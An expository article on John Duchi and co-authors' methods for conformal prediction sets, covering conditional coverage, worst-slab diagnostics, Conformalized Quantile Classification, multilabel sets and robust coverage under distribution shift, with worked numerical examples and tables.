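# John Duchi's work on valid confidence sets and prediction under distribution shift

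## What a prediction set guarantees and how to check it

A prediction set, also called a confidence set, is the set of answers that a method outputs for one input instead of a single best guess. An image classifier might output "wolf" for a sharp photograph and "wolf or husky" for a blurred one. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The user picks a target coverage of 1 − α, where α is the error rate they will accept. If α = 0.1, the sets should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time.

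John Duchi, a statistician at Stanford University, worked with Maxime Cauchois, Suyash Gupta and Alnur Ali, also of Stanford, to develop methods for building these sets. The methods in *Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) make coverage more even across easy and hard inputs. Those in *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) keep coverage near the target when new data differ from old data by a bounded amount.

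*Knowing what you know* argues that average accuracy is not enough reason to trust a model. An accuracy of 80 percent describes a whole test set and does not show whether the model is right about a particular image. The paper asks for confidence that is valid for any distribution of the data, not just under modelling assumptions, and does not accept a confidence figure that a network has merely learned to output. *Robust Validation* uses the same argument against training models to withstand changes in the data. Cauchois and colleagues write that such models are often conservative, seem to give up accuracy, may still fail under natural changes, and come with few tools for checking them on new data. The paper therefore leaves the model as it is and attaches a guarantee to its output.

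### Split conformal prediction

Both papers start from split conformal prediction, the standard way to get such a guarantee. It works with any model and has five steps.

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training part and a calibration part, and train the model on the training part only.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when answer y fits input x badly according to the model. For a model μ that predicts a number, the usual choice is the absolute error |μ(x) − y|. For a classifier it can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y.
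3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples with its true answer, and sort the scores.
4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold τ, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, output every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ τ.

*Knowing what you know* uses scores with the opposite sign, so likely answers score high, but the resulting sets are the same. The preprint of *Robust Validation* uses the same sign as above but has α in a few places where it should have 1 − α. Duchi (2025) gives the correct formula in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*.

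With n = 19 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose the model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, each score is the absolute error of a prediction, and the 18th smallest is 4 mmHg. For a new patient with a predicted fall of 12 mmHg, the prediction set runs from 8 to 16 mmHg.

Coverage follows from counting ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input with its true answer, which the user does not know. The set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ τ. Suppose the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list of all the scores, with ties broken at random. If it lands in one of the first k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ places, it is no larger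 than the threshold. This happens with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α. With 19 calibration scores and α = 0.1, k is 18, so coverage is at least 18/20, or 90 percent. When no two scores tie, coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Very small calibration samples give useless prediction sets. With eight calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold should be the ninth smallest score. There are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. At this α, a finite threshold requires at least nine examples.

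Coverage holds regardless of the model's quality. A poor model makes large errors, which raise the threshold and widen the sets. The argument does require exchangeability, which independent draws from a single distribution satisfy. Exchangeability fails if the model was trained on the calibration examples, because their scores are then too small. It also fails if the distribution of new data changes, even if only the mix of inputs is different.

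The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. A user has just one sample, and an unlucky one can set the threshold too low. Duchi restates a bound showing that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²) over the calibration sample, coverage is at least 1 − α − γ. He also proves a sharper version whose error is of order √(α(1−α)/n). For 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the older bound guarantees at least 86.1 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, and the sharper one guarantees at least 87.2 percent. With a few thousand calibration examples, this source of error is small.

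### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

The rank argument treats the new input as a random draw, so it proves marginal coverage, which is the coverage averaged over all inputs. Conditional coverage is the coverage at each input, or within a particular group of inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a clinic. If patients under 25 make up no more than 5 percent of the clinic's patients, a doctor's predicted ranges can be right for 95 percent of patients overall and for none of those under 25, because higher coverage among older patients can make up for it.

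Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that any method guaranteeing coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, again without assumptions about the distribution, produces uselessly large sets. The result applies to inputs that individually have probability zero, as every input does when the features are continuous. If the answer is a number, the prediction set at such an input has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. If the answer is a label, the set includes each label with probability at least 1 − α, even if the label is implausible. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the expected size of the set is at least 900.

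The reason is that a finite sample gives no information about a region that contains none of its points. A neighbourhood of the new input can be so small that all n examples will very probably miss it. Two distributions that are identical outside this neighbourhood but have completely different answers inside it will then generate almost the same samples, and so almost the same prediction sets. A method that is valid under both has to include the answers of both, and since the answers inside the neighbourhood could be anything, it has to include nearly everything. Barber and colleagues note that one method does have perfect conditional coverage, but it outputs the whole number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, which gives the user no information about the answer.

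Assuming that the distribution changes smoothly from one input to the next removes the obstacle as the sample grows, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. Barber and colleagues looked for a compromise that doesn't need this assumption, asking for coverage of 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Split conformal prediction achieves this if run at the stricter level 1 − αδ. Even if all the errors fell inside one group of share δ, the error rate there would be αδ/δ = α. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means using 99.5 percent intervals instead of 95 percent ones, which can make them far wider. Their main theorem is that no distribution-free method with the same guarantee does essentially better in average length.

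Useful guarantees are possible if they protect fewer groups. Coverage within each of a fixed list of groups, such as age bands, is easy to achieve by calibrating separately in each. For larger families of groups, the answer depends on the family's VC dimension, roughly the largest number of points that its members can separate in every possible way. Barber and colleagues show that useful intervals exist when this dimension is well below δn/log²n, but not when it exceeds about twice the sample size. The family of all balls in d dimensions has VC dimension d + 1, as does the family of all half-spaces, so both are manageable with enough data. Their method gives each input the largest threshold of any group that contains it, and finding that maximum can take a lot of computation. Later researchers replaced groups with weighting functions of the input and required correct weighted coverage only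 for a limited class of these functions. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this as a partial way around the impossibility result.

Duchi and his co-authors instead keep the marginal guarantee, let the threshold vary with the input, hoping to make coverage more even, and then measure how even it is.

### Worst-slab coverage

Measuring conditional coverage on real data is awkward, because each input usually occurs once and the set either contains its answer or does not. Some pooling of inputs is unavoidable. In *Knowing what you know*, Cauchois and colleagues pool them in slabs. A slab is the slice of the input space between two parallel planes, that is, all inputs x with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b for a direction v and two numbers a < b. The worst-slab coverage in direction v is the lowest coverage in any such slice that holds at least a share δ of the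 data:

For a direction v, WSC(v) is the smallest share of covered examples in any slab a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b, with a < b, that contains at least δn examples.

The computation projects every test input onto v and sorts the examples by the result. Each example is scored 1 if its prediction set contains the true answer and 0 if not. The final value is the lowest average score over any run of at least δn consecutive examples, which fast algorithms can find. The paper's experiments use 1,000 random directions with δ = 0.2, and the paper plots the distribution of the results. If conditional coverage were perfect and test data unlimited, every result would equal 1 − α.

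Test data are limited, and the authors bound the resulting error. Let V be the collection of directions, |V| their number, d the dimension of the input and n the number of test examples. The test examples must play no part in building the sets. Then, with high probability, measured and true coverage differ by at most a constant times

√( min{d, log|V|} · log n / (δn) )

in all the slabs at once. The formula is kind to high dimensions, since with 1,000 directions log|V| is about 7 however large d may be. It is less kind to small samples. The authors' test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used 10,000 images. With δ = 0.2 the expression comes to about 0.18, before multiplication by a constant whose value they do not give. For their test on the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, with 1,000 images, it is about 0.49. The bound describes how the error shrinks with more data. It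 cannot certify that a shortfall of a few percentage points is real.

### How the check can mislead

Worst-slab coverage can miss a real failure. Cauchois and colleagues explain in *Robust Validation* that searching all directions means minimising a non-convex function over a d-dimensional space, which becomes intractable when d is large. Random directions are a poor substitute. The ImageNet inputs have 1,536 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. Even the closest of 1,000 draws typically lies about 85 degrees away from the direction in which coverage is worst. A slab across such a direction can contain well-covered and badly covered inputs in nearly their usual proportions, in which case its coverage is close to the average. Strong correlation between features reduces the problem, because random projections then mostly follow the few directions in which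 the inputs vary most.

The check can also miss small groups with poor coverage. If 2 percent of the inputs have no coverage and the rest have 90 percent, even a slab that holds a fifth of the data and contains the whole group has 81 percent coverage. A group shaped like a ball or a scattered cluster may not fit into any one slab.

A false alarm, the opposite error, is at least as serious. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, tested several measures on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each input had eight features, only one of which mattered. It controlled how widely the answers scattered. One collection of prediction sets came from split conformal prediction with a single width for all inputs, so coverage was too high where the scatter was small and too low where it was large. The other came from the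 true distribution and had exactly 90 percent coverage at every input. The results on 1,500 test points were as follows.

| Measure | Ideal reading | Single-width sets | Perfect sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.9 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster of inputs | 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Average coverage gap across clusters | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Excess risk of the target coverage (L₁) | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |

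The perfect sets score almost as badly as the faulty ones on worst-slab coverage, and Braun and colleagues report that the measure still performed poorly with 50,000 test points. This happens because the measure searches for the lowest reading. Under perfect conditional coverage, every slab has an expected reading of 1 − α, but individual readings vary by chance, and the search picks out the lowest. In a second simulation, Braun and colleagues assigned hits and misses at random, with no relation to the inputs, and the average reading fell further below the target as the dimension grew. This is consistent with the error bound, which allows for readings below 1 − α, but it means that a low reading does not by itself show that conditional coverage is poor.

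Comparisons between methods are more reliable. When two methods are tested on the same data and directions, the search is the same for both, so part of the bias cancels. Cauchois and colleagues report such paired differences. Worst-slab coverage ranked the methods correctly in a two-dimensional simulation where they could compute the true conditional coverage, and it also ranked the two collections in the table correctly. To interpret one method's worst-slab coverage on its own, a user can repeat the search on randomly assigned hits and misses, as in the second simulation of Braun and colleagues, and see how low the minimum falls by chance.

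The cluster-based measures fail in the opposite direction, barely separating the two collections, because clustering on eight features mostly groups inputs by the seven that do not matter. Braun and colleagues propose the measure in the last row, the excess risk of the target coverage. They train a classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the true answer, then test it on held-out examples. If coverage is 1 − α everywhere, no classifier can beat the constant forecast 1 − α, so any real improvement on that forecast shows that coverage differs from 1 − α for some inputs. The L₁ version estimates the average distance between conditional coverage and the target. For the single-width sets, it gave 0.091, close to the true distance of 0.098.

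Apart from sampling noise, the measure can only understate the problem. This makes false alarms rarer, but a value near zero may mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier is too weak to find the pattern. The measure is also an average, so a group that makes up 2 percent of inputs and has no coverage at all adds only 0.018 to it. Someone worried about small groups still has reason to look for the slice with the worst coverage.

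## Building label sets with more even coverage

Split conformal prediction applies one threshold to every input. If 70 percent of the inputs are easy to classify, the label sets can contain the true label for all of those but only 67 percent of the rest, and still have 90 percent average coverage. In *Knowing what you know*, Cauchois and colleagues use a lower threshold for easy inputs and a higher one for hard inputs. Their method, Conformalized Quantile Classification (CQC), adapts a 2019 technique by Romano, Patterson and Candès from predicting numbers to predicting labels.

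### Conformalized Quantile Classification

CQC has five steps.

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts.
2. Train the classifier on the first part, which fixes the nonconformity score s(x, y).
3. On the second part, compute the score of each example's true label. Fit a function h(x) that estimates the 1 − α quantile of this score for inputs like x.
4. On the third part, which has n₃ examples, compute the difference s(x, y) − h(x) for each true label. Take the ⌈(n₃+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest difference as the correction Q.
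5. For a new input x, output every label k with s(x, k) ≤ h(x) + Q.

Step 3 uses the pinball loss, a penalty whose average is smallest when the threshold h is a quantile of the scores. If the true label's score s is above h, the penalty is (1 − α)(s − h). If it is below, the penalty is α(h − s). With α = 0.1, raising h slightly reduces the penalty by 0.9 per unit for every score above h and increases it by 0.1 per unit for every score below. These changes balance when one score in ten lies above h, which makes h the 90 percent quantile. Because h can vary with x, the aim is to reach this balance separately for different kinds of input.

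Suppose h(x) = 1.2 for a blurred photograph and Q = 0.1, so the threshold is 1.3. If "wolf" scores 0.3, "husky" 1.25 and "fox" 2.0, the prediction set is wolf and husky. For a sharp photograph with h(x) = 0.4, the threshold would be 0.5, and the same three scores would leave only wolf. Q is the same for both photographs and can be negative, which shrinks the sets if h was too high overall.

Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α however bad the classifier or the estimate h is, because the differences in step 4 are themselves nonconformity scores and the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies to them unchanged. Only the third part of the data has to be separate, and steps 2 and 3 can use the same examples. Because Q is a single number, it can correct an h that is too low on average, but not one that is too low for some inputs and too high for others.

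Conditional coverage therefore depends on how good h is. Cauchois and colleagues prove that CQC achieves it as the amount of data grows without limit, provided the scores converge to a fixed function and h converges to the true quantile of those scores. The probability that CQC outputs anything other than the ideal set then goes to zero. Some competing methods require the scores to converge to the true log-probabilities of the labels. CQC does not, but Cauchois and colleagues still call their assumption strong. If the limiting scores also rank the labels by their true probability, the ideal set is the smallest one with the required coverage at every input.

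The theorem applies to a version of CQC that adds a small random number to the scores, the same number for every label of a given input. The random number is needed because labels are discrete. If one label has a probability of 97 percent, any set that includes it has at least 97 percent coverage and any set that omits it has at most 3 percent, so no fixed set has exactly 90 percent. Adding the random number keeps the labels in the same order but sometimes leaves the likely label out, which makes intermediate coverage possible. It also prevents ties between scores, so marginal coverage cannot exceed the target by much. Some sets come out empty as a result. The authors advise replacing an empty set with the single most likely label, which can only raise coverage.

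### Inputs with several labels

A photograph can show a person, a chair and a table at once. With K possible labels there are 2^K combinations, or 1,048,576 for 20 labels, so listing the combinations in a set one by one soon becomes impractical. Separate yes-or-no predictions for each label are easy to compute, but their errors can add up, so twenty predictions with 99 percent coverage each guarantee only 80 percent coverage for the whole combination. Earlier conformal methods either ignored the connections between labels or, like one by Papadopoulos (2014), took them into account but produced sets that were hard to write down.

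Cauchois and colleagues report an inner set of labels taken to be present and an outer set of labels that may be present. With probability at least 1 − α, every label in the inner set is correct and the outer set contains every correct label. If the inner set is "person" and the outer set is "person, chair, table", four combinations remain possible.

The method finds the two sets by scoring each whole combination of labels and running CQC on the scores. A combination is acceptable if its score is at most h(x) + Q. The inner set contains the labels that appear in every acceptable combination, and the outer set contains those that appear in at least one. The two sets allow every acceptable combination and possibly some others, so their coverage is at least that of CQC. No narrower pair of sets would allow every acceptable combination.

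This requires, for each label, the lowest score among all combinations that contain it and the lowest among all that do not. Searching 2^K combinations would defeat the purpose, so the authors use a tree-structured score:

s(x, y) = Σₖ φₖ(yₖ, x) + Σ₍ₖ,ₗ₎ ψₖₗ(yₖ, yₗ, x)

Here yₖ records whether label k is present. Each φ term measures how badly that choice fits the input, and each ψ term measures how badly two connected labels fit together. The connections form a tree, so they link all the labels without making a loop. The calculation can therefore start with the labels at the ends of the branches. For each of these, it finds the better choice, present or absent, both for when its neighbour is present and for when it is absent, and passes the two resulting scores to that neighbour. One sweep towards the root and one sweep back give all 2K minima in time proportional to K.

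The paper gives two ways of building the tree. ArbiTree needs only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions and connects labels according to how often they agree or disagree in the training data. PGM, short for probabilistic graphical model, also uses the classifier's numerical score for each label. It fits a small model to every pair of labels, estimates how much one label reveals about the other once the input is known, and builds the tree from the most informative pairs. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best tree. A poor tree makes the sets larger but does not affect the coverage guarantee.

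Inner and outer sets work badly when labels exclude one another. Suppose the acceptable answers are "cat only", "dog only" and "horse only". No label appears in all three answers, so the inner set is empty, and each label appears in one of them, so the outer set contains all three. Together, the two sets allow every combination of the three labels, which makes eight answers instead of three, including "no animal" and "all three animals". With 20 such labels, they would allow 1,048,576 answers instead of 20.

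The fix is to output a union of boxes, where each box contains every label combination between one inner set and one outer set. The method picks m labels and builds a separate box for each of the 2^m ways those labels can be present or absent. Picking cat and dog in the example gives one box for "cat only", one for "dog only" and one for "horse only", while the box for cat and dog together is empty, so the union contains exactly the three answers. With 20 mutually exclusive labels, picking two still leaves 262,146 combinations, about a quarter of the original number. Duchi and his coauthors suggest picking the two undecided labels with the most negative correlation in the training data.

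### The experiments of 2020

The first simulation reproduces the uneven coverage that CQC is meant to fix. Cauchois and colleagues drew 100,000 points in the plane from four overlapping bell-shaped groups, one with 70 percent of the points and three with 10 percent each. The large group was easy to separate from the others, but the small ones were hard to tell apart. With a coverage target of 90 percent, the standard method covered nearly all of the easiest 70 percent of the points, mostly the large group, and fell short on the remaining 30 percent. CQC covered the small groups better with sets of similar size, though it did not match the ideal sets, which the researchers could compute because they knew the distribution.

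For ImageNet, the authors used an existing network that chooses the correct class from 1,000 options for 80.3 percent of images. They fitted h on 30,000 images and calibrated on 10,000, with a target coverage of 90 percent. They also tested a method that Romano, Sesia and Candès published in 2020, after the first version of *Knowing what you know* appeared. That method also aims for even coverage, and achieves it if the classifier's probabilities are correct.

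| Method | Worst-slab coverage compared with standard method | Images with at most 2 labels in the set | Very large sets | Coverage when the set is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split conformal | – | about 80% | not reported | above target |
| CQC | 3–5 points higher | 80% | all 1,000 classes for about 2% of images | near target |
| Romano, Sesia and Candès | 5–7 points higher | 75% | 200 or more classes for about 5% of images | below target |

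The rival method did better on worst-slab coverage, the paper's own measure. CQC did better when images were grouped by the size of their prediction sets, with coverage near 90 percent at almost every size. Both methods have larger average set sizes than the standard method, which the typical set size hides. CQC sometimes returns all 1,000 classes, and these sets add about 20 labels to its average. A set of all classes always contains the true one, so some of CQC's gain in coverage may come from sets that carry no information. A user could treat such a set as a signal to pass the image to a person.

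The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the target coverage was 95 percent. The network was right 92.5 percent of the time, so a single label was nearly always enough and there was little unevenness in coverage to remove.

The experiments on several labels compared the two trees with a direct method that sets thresholds for the inner and outer sets from individual label scores and ignores connections between labels. In a simulation with five labels linked by hidden causes, the target coverage was 80 percent. PGM reached it for 75 percent of inputs and the direct method for 60 percent. Part of this difference probably arises because PGM's inner and outer sets had higher average coverage.

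Pascal VOC is a collection of about 21,500 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, such as birds, boats and people. The target was again 80 percent coverage. In most of the random directions, both trees had higher worst-slab coverage than the direct method. PGM did so with inner and outer sets of about the same size as the direct method's. ArbiTree's sets had the required coverage but were so large that the authors call them essentially uninformative. It had less information because it used yes-or-no predictions, which don't show how confident the classifier is. Replacing PGM's single box with a union of four brought average coverage closer to the target and reduced the number of possible combinations for more than half of the images, by a factor of up to four.

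These results support CQC as a way to even out coverage in practice, but its finite-sample guarantee is still only marginal.

### Coverage over weighted groups

In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (NeurIPS 2025), Duchi proved that a simpler procedure has a guarantee for many groups at once. It fits h on the calibration data with the pinball loss, then keeps every answer with s(x, y) ≤ h(x). It uses neither a third part of the data nor a correction Q.

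The function h has to be a weighted sum of d chosen features of the input. If the features mark membership of d separate age bands, h is one number per band, and minimizing the pinball loss sets each number to the 1 − α quantile of the scores in that band. Coverage on the calibration data is then about 1 − α in every band. Other features give a similar result for weighted coverage, in which some inputs count more than others. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each feature's coefficient is zero, so weighted coverage on the calibration data is about 1 − α whenever the weighting of the inputs is itself a weighted sum of the features. Coverage within a group is the case where members count 1 and everyone else counts 0.

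New data will differ somewhat from the calibration data, and the theorem bounds the difference. For d groups, which may overlap, the error rate within every group G satisfies

error rate in G ≤ α + c · [ √( (α / P(G)) · (d log n + t) / n ) + (d log n + t) / (P(G) · n) ]

with probability at least 1 − 3 log₂(n) · e^(−t) over the calibration sample. The terms are as follows.

- n is the number of calibration examples, and P(G) is the share of inputs that belong to the group. Their product is the number of calibration examples to expect from the group, so small groups have looser bounds.
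- d log n is the price of protecting d groups at the same time.
- t sets the certainty. A larger t makes the bound looser and more likely to hold.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the data and whose value the paper does not give.
- The square root is the main term for large n, and it shrinks with α. The last term matters mostly when the group has few examples.

Suppose there are ten groups, one of which has a fifth of the inputs, with α = 0.1 and 95 percent certainty. For that group, the expression in square brackets is about 0.12 with 10,000 calibration examples, which is more than α, and about 0.009 with a million. Like the bound for worst-slab coverage, this bound is of little use as a certificate for a moderate sample.

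Duchi's rate is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. Areces, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi proved in 2024 that for any method that sets score thresholds in this way, some distribution produces a weighted coverage error of order √(dα(1−α)/n).

His main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. He fitted a classifier on 50,000 images and the thresholds on 10,000, using ten random projections of the input as features for h and a coverage target of 90 percent. He measured coverage on slices of the test images, the top and bottom fifth along each projection. Coverage varied substantially more from slice to slice with a single fixed threshold than with the fitted h, which kept it near 90 percent. The slices lay along the same ten directions that h used as features, so the experiment does not show what happens in groups that the user did not anticipate.

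The experiment also included full conformal prediction, in the form that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed for weighted groups. This method includes the new input in the fit, so it must solve a new optimisation problem for every prediction, but it can achieve coverage of exactly 1 − α in every chosen group. On CIFAR-100 its coverage across the slices was similar to that of the simpler procedure, though its average coverage was slightly above the target and the simpler procedure's was slightly below. The simpler procedure was roughly 8,000 times faster.

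The shortfall grows when there are many features and few calibration examples. In a simulation with 20 group features, Duchi found clear undercoverage with fewer than about 20 calibration examples per feature. An approximation by Bai and colleagues (2021), derived for normally distributed inputs, puts average coverage at 1 − α − (d/n)(½ − α). With ten examples per feature and α = 0.1, this is 86 percent instead of 90. Duchi therefore tried fitting h at a stricter level,

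α′ = (α − d/(2n)) / (1 − d/n),

which is about 0.056 in this case. The adjustment worked well in the simulation, but he has no proof that it works in general, and at five examples per feature α′ is already zero.

CQC's correction Q would restore average coverage, but it would require setting aside more data and would not guarantee coverage for the groups. Duchi leaves open whether a method can correct the shortfall within groups and still be as fast as split conformal prediction. The 2024 lower bound applies to errors in both directions, so it does not rule out a much smaller error for a method that only has to avoid undercoverage. Duchi suggests estimating the shortfall by leaving out calibration examples one at a time.

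## Widening the sets to cover a given amount of shift

The guarantees so far assume that new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Robust Validation*, which Cauchois and colleagues published in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in 2024, instead assumes a limit on how far the distribution moves. The user chooses a radius ρ, and the method raises the threshold until coverage stays near 1 − α for every new distribution within ρ of the old one. The score can be the difference s(x, y) − h(x) from CQC, so a user can even out coverage first and then widen the sets.

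### Measuring the shift

Let P₀ be the calibration distribution and P the distribution of the new data. The likelihood ratio dP/dP₀ is the number of times more common a case is under P than under P₀. An f-divergence is the average of a penalty on this ratio:

D_f(P‖P₀) = ∫ f(dP/dP₀) dP₀

The penalty f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so cases that are equally common before and after the shift add no penalty.

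- f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which is half the variance of the likelihood ratio.
- f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.
- f(t) = |t − 1| gives twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P₀ assign to any event.

Suppose half of the calibration photographs show daytime scenes and half show night scenes. If the new mix is 60 to 40 and nothing else changes, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the chi-squared divergence is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. A divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a mix of about 57 to 43.

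The ball of radius ρ around P₀ contains every distribution P with D_f(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ. For photographs, these are distributions over thousands of pixels, and searching them would be very hard. But coverage depends only on the scores of the true answers, so the data processing inequality reduces the problem to one dimension. By this inequality, applying the same function to data from two distributions cannot increase their f-divergence. This is because the likelihood ratio at a given score is an average of the ratios of all the cases with that score, and the value of a convex f at an average is at most the average of its values. So if the data distribution shifts by at most ρ, the score distribution does too.

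The scores may also shift much less than the data. If a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient whose outcomes the model predicts equally well, the data change a lot but the scores barely change. The method protects against such changes even when the data move further than ρ.

### The worst-case quantile

The central result of *Robust Validation* is that the threshold needed to cover every distribution in the ball is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, at a level higher than 1 − α.

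To see why, fix a threshold q. Let β be the probability that a score is at most q before the shift, and z the same probability after it. These are the old and new coverage. Now record only whether each score is above q or not. By the data processing inequality, the full shift has at least the divergence of this two-way split, which is

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β))

One shift has exactly this divergence. It multiplies the probability of every score up to q by z/β and of every score above q by (1 − z)/(1 − β). The lowest coverage that any shift in the ball can cause is therefore

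g(β) = the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which the expression above is at most ρ

The worst shift only moves probability from below the threshold to above it, because rearranging the scores within either side would add to the divergence without lowering coverage.

To keep coverage at 1 − α after the worst shift, the threshold must be set at a level β with g(β) ≥ 1 − α. The smallest such level, g⁻¹(1 − α), depends on f, ρ and α but not on the model or P₀, and binary search finds it quickly.

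For the chi-squared divergence, the two-way expression simplifies to (z − β)²/(2β(1 − β)). Setting this equal to ρ gives

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)), or 0 if this is negative

g⁻¹(τ) = [τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρτ(1 − τ))] / (1 + 2ρ)

The preprint of *Robust Validation* and its revised version both give the formula for g with f(t) = (t − 1)², but the formula is correct for f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the paper's definition of the chi-squared divergence elsewhere. Without the ½, the formula would have no 2 under the root. Anyone who takes a value of ρ from another source should check which definition it uses, because the same shift has twice the divergence under (t − 1)².

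With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the level rises from 90 to 93.5 percent. Under the worst shift, the share of scores above the threshold grows from 6.5 to 10 percent, so the hardest cases become about 1.5 times as common. With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 935th.

### The coverage theorem

The derivation treats P₀ as known, but the user has only n calibration scores. Theorem 1 of *Robust Validation* accounts for this. It assumes that the scores are independent draws from P₀ and that the new example is independent of them. Write ρ* for the true divergence of the new scores from P₀, which may differ from the chosen ρ, and mark each g with the radius it uses. Then

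coverage ≥ g_ρ*( ⌈n · g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) )

By the rank argument for split conformal prediction, average coverage before the shift is at least the fraction in brackets. The outer g_ρ* lowers this bound by the most coverage that a shift of size ρ* can remove. We can apply g_ρ* to average coverage because g is convex, so the average of g is at least g of the average.

Two corollaries apply if the true shift is no larger than the chosen radius. The first is that coverage is at least 1 − α − c/(n + 1), where c is the level g⁻¹(1 − α) times the slope of g at that level. In the example, c is about 1.17, so with n = 1,000 calibration scores, coverage is at most 0.12 percentage points below the target. The second is that multiplying the level by 1 + 1/n removes this shortfall. In the example, that means using the 936th score instead of the 935th, which gives coverage of at least 90 percent.

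If the true shift is larger than ρ, the guaranteed coverage falls gradually. The table gives the minimum coverage of sets widened for ρ = 0.01, with 1,000 calibration scores and a 90 percent target.

| True chi-squared divergence | Widened sets (936th score) | Standard sets (901st score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.05 | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 76.6% |
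| 0.5 | 68.9% | 60.0% |

These are worst cases for each size of shift. Another shift of the same size may lower coverage less, and one that makes easy inputs more common raises it. The guarantee is still marginal, though the average is now over the new distribution.

### How much the ball contains

A ball contains many shifts that may not worry a user. Suppose the user fears that new data will come from only a third of the old population, without knowing which third. The likelihood ratio is then 3 inside that third and 0 outside it, so the chi-squared divergence is ⅓ × ½ × 2² + ⅔ × ½ × 1² = 1. Protecting against every shift in the ball of radius 1 requires the 99.5 percent quantile, while protecting only against shifts of this kind requires the 96.7 percent quantile, which is the stricter level 1 − αδ of Barber and colleagues with δ = ⅓.

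The gap comes from more extreme distributions that have the same divergence. In the worst of them, the hardest 0.46 percent of cases become 22 times as common and make up a tenth of the new data. With 1,000 calibration scores, protecting against this shift requires setting the threshold at the 997th smallest score, so it depends on the few largest scores in the sample. With fewer than 218 calibration examples, the corrected threshold is infinite.

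The choice of f can matter even more than this. Restricting the data to a third produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is log 3, or about 1.1, but a KL ball of that radius requires the 99.99993 percent quantile. The corrected threshold would be finite only with about 1.5 million calibration examples. KL penalises large likelihood ratios less severely than chi-squared does, so its ball includes distributions in which extremely rare cases become common. For small shifts, KL and chi-squared give similar results, and a KL radius of 0.01 requires the 93.7 percent quantile.

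The larger sets protect against changes that no restriction of the inputs can describe, including changes in how the answer depends on the input. Whether this protection justifies the larger sets depends on how much the user knows about the shift.

### Cases that the calibration data could not contain

The chi-squared and KL divergences are infinite if new data include cases that have probability zero under P₀, and no radius is then large enough to cover the shift. But only the scores matter for coverage. A new camera may produce pictures unlike any earlier ones, and this causes no difficulty if the scores of their true labels fall in the usual range. The problem remains when the new scores fall outside the range possible under P₀.

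Total variation can handle this case, because it lets a small share of the probability move anywhere. Cauchois and colleagues show that if the total variation distance is at most v, the quantile at level 1 − α + v gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 1/n. For v = 0.03 and α = 0.1, this is the 93 percent quantile. The distance has to stay below α, because if more than a tenth of new cases could have arbitrarily high scores, no finite threshold would guarantee 90 percent coverage.

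These divergences don't measure how far scores move. A change in lighting might raise every score by a tiny amount, which hardly affects the sets but can produce a large or even infinite divergence. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, and *Robust Validation* also shows how to compute the worst-case quantile for it. For a candidate threshold t, the shift that creates the most errors with a given amount of movement pushes scores from just below t to just above it. The method raises t until the allowed amount of movement can no longer bring the error rate above α.

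Lévy-Prokhorov balls allow both small local movements and arbitrary changes to a share of the probability. Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) use a separate radius for each, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Environments Shift*. If every score can rise by up to ε and a further share κ of the cases can take any score, the safe threshold is the quantile at level 1 − α + κ, plus ε. With ε = 0, this is the total variation rule. The user must choose two numbers instead of one, and ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the score.

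Rahaman and colleagues apply this to a vehicle that plans a path among moving agents. They calibrate on synthetic data from a generative model that accounts for current conditions, such as traffic density, and use the robust threshold to allow for differences between the synthetic and real data. The ball can be smaller if the generator is good, because it no longer has to cover the whole change in conditions.

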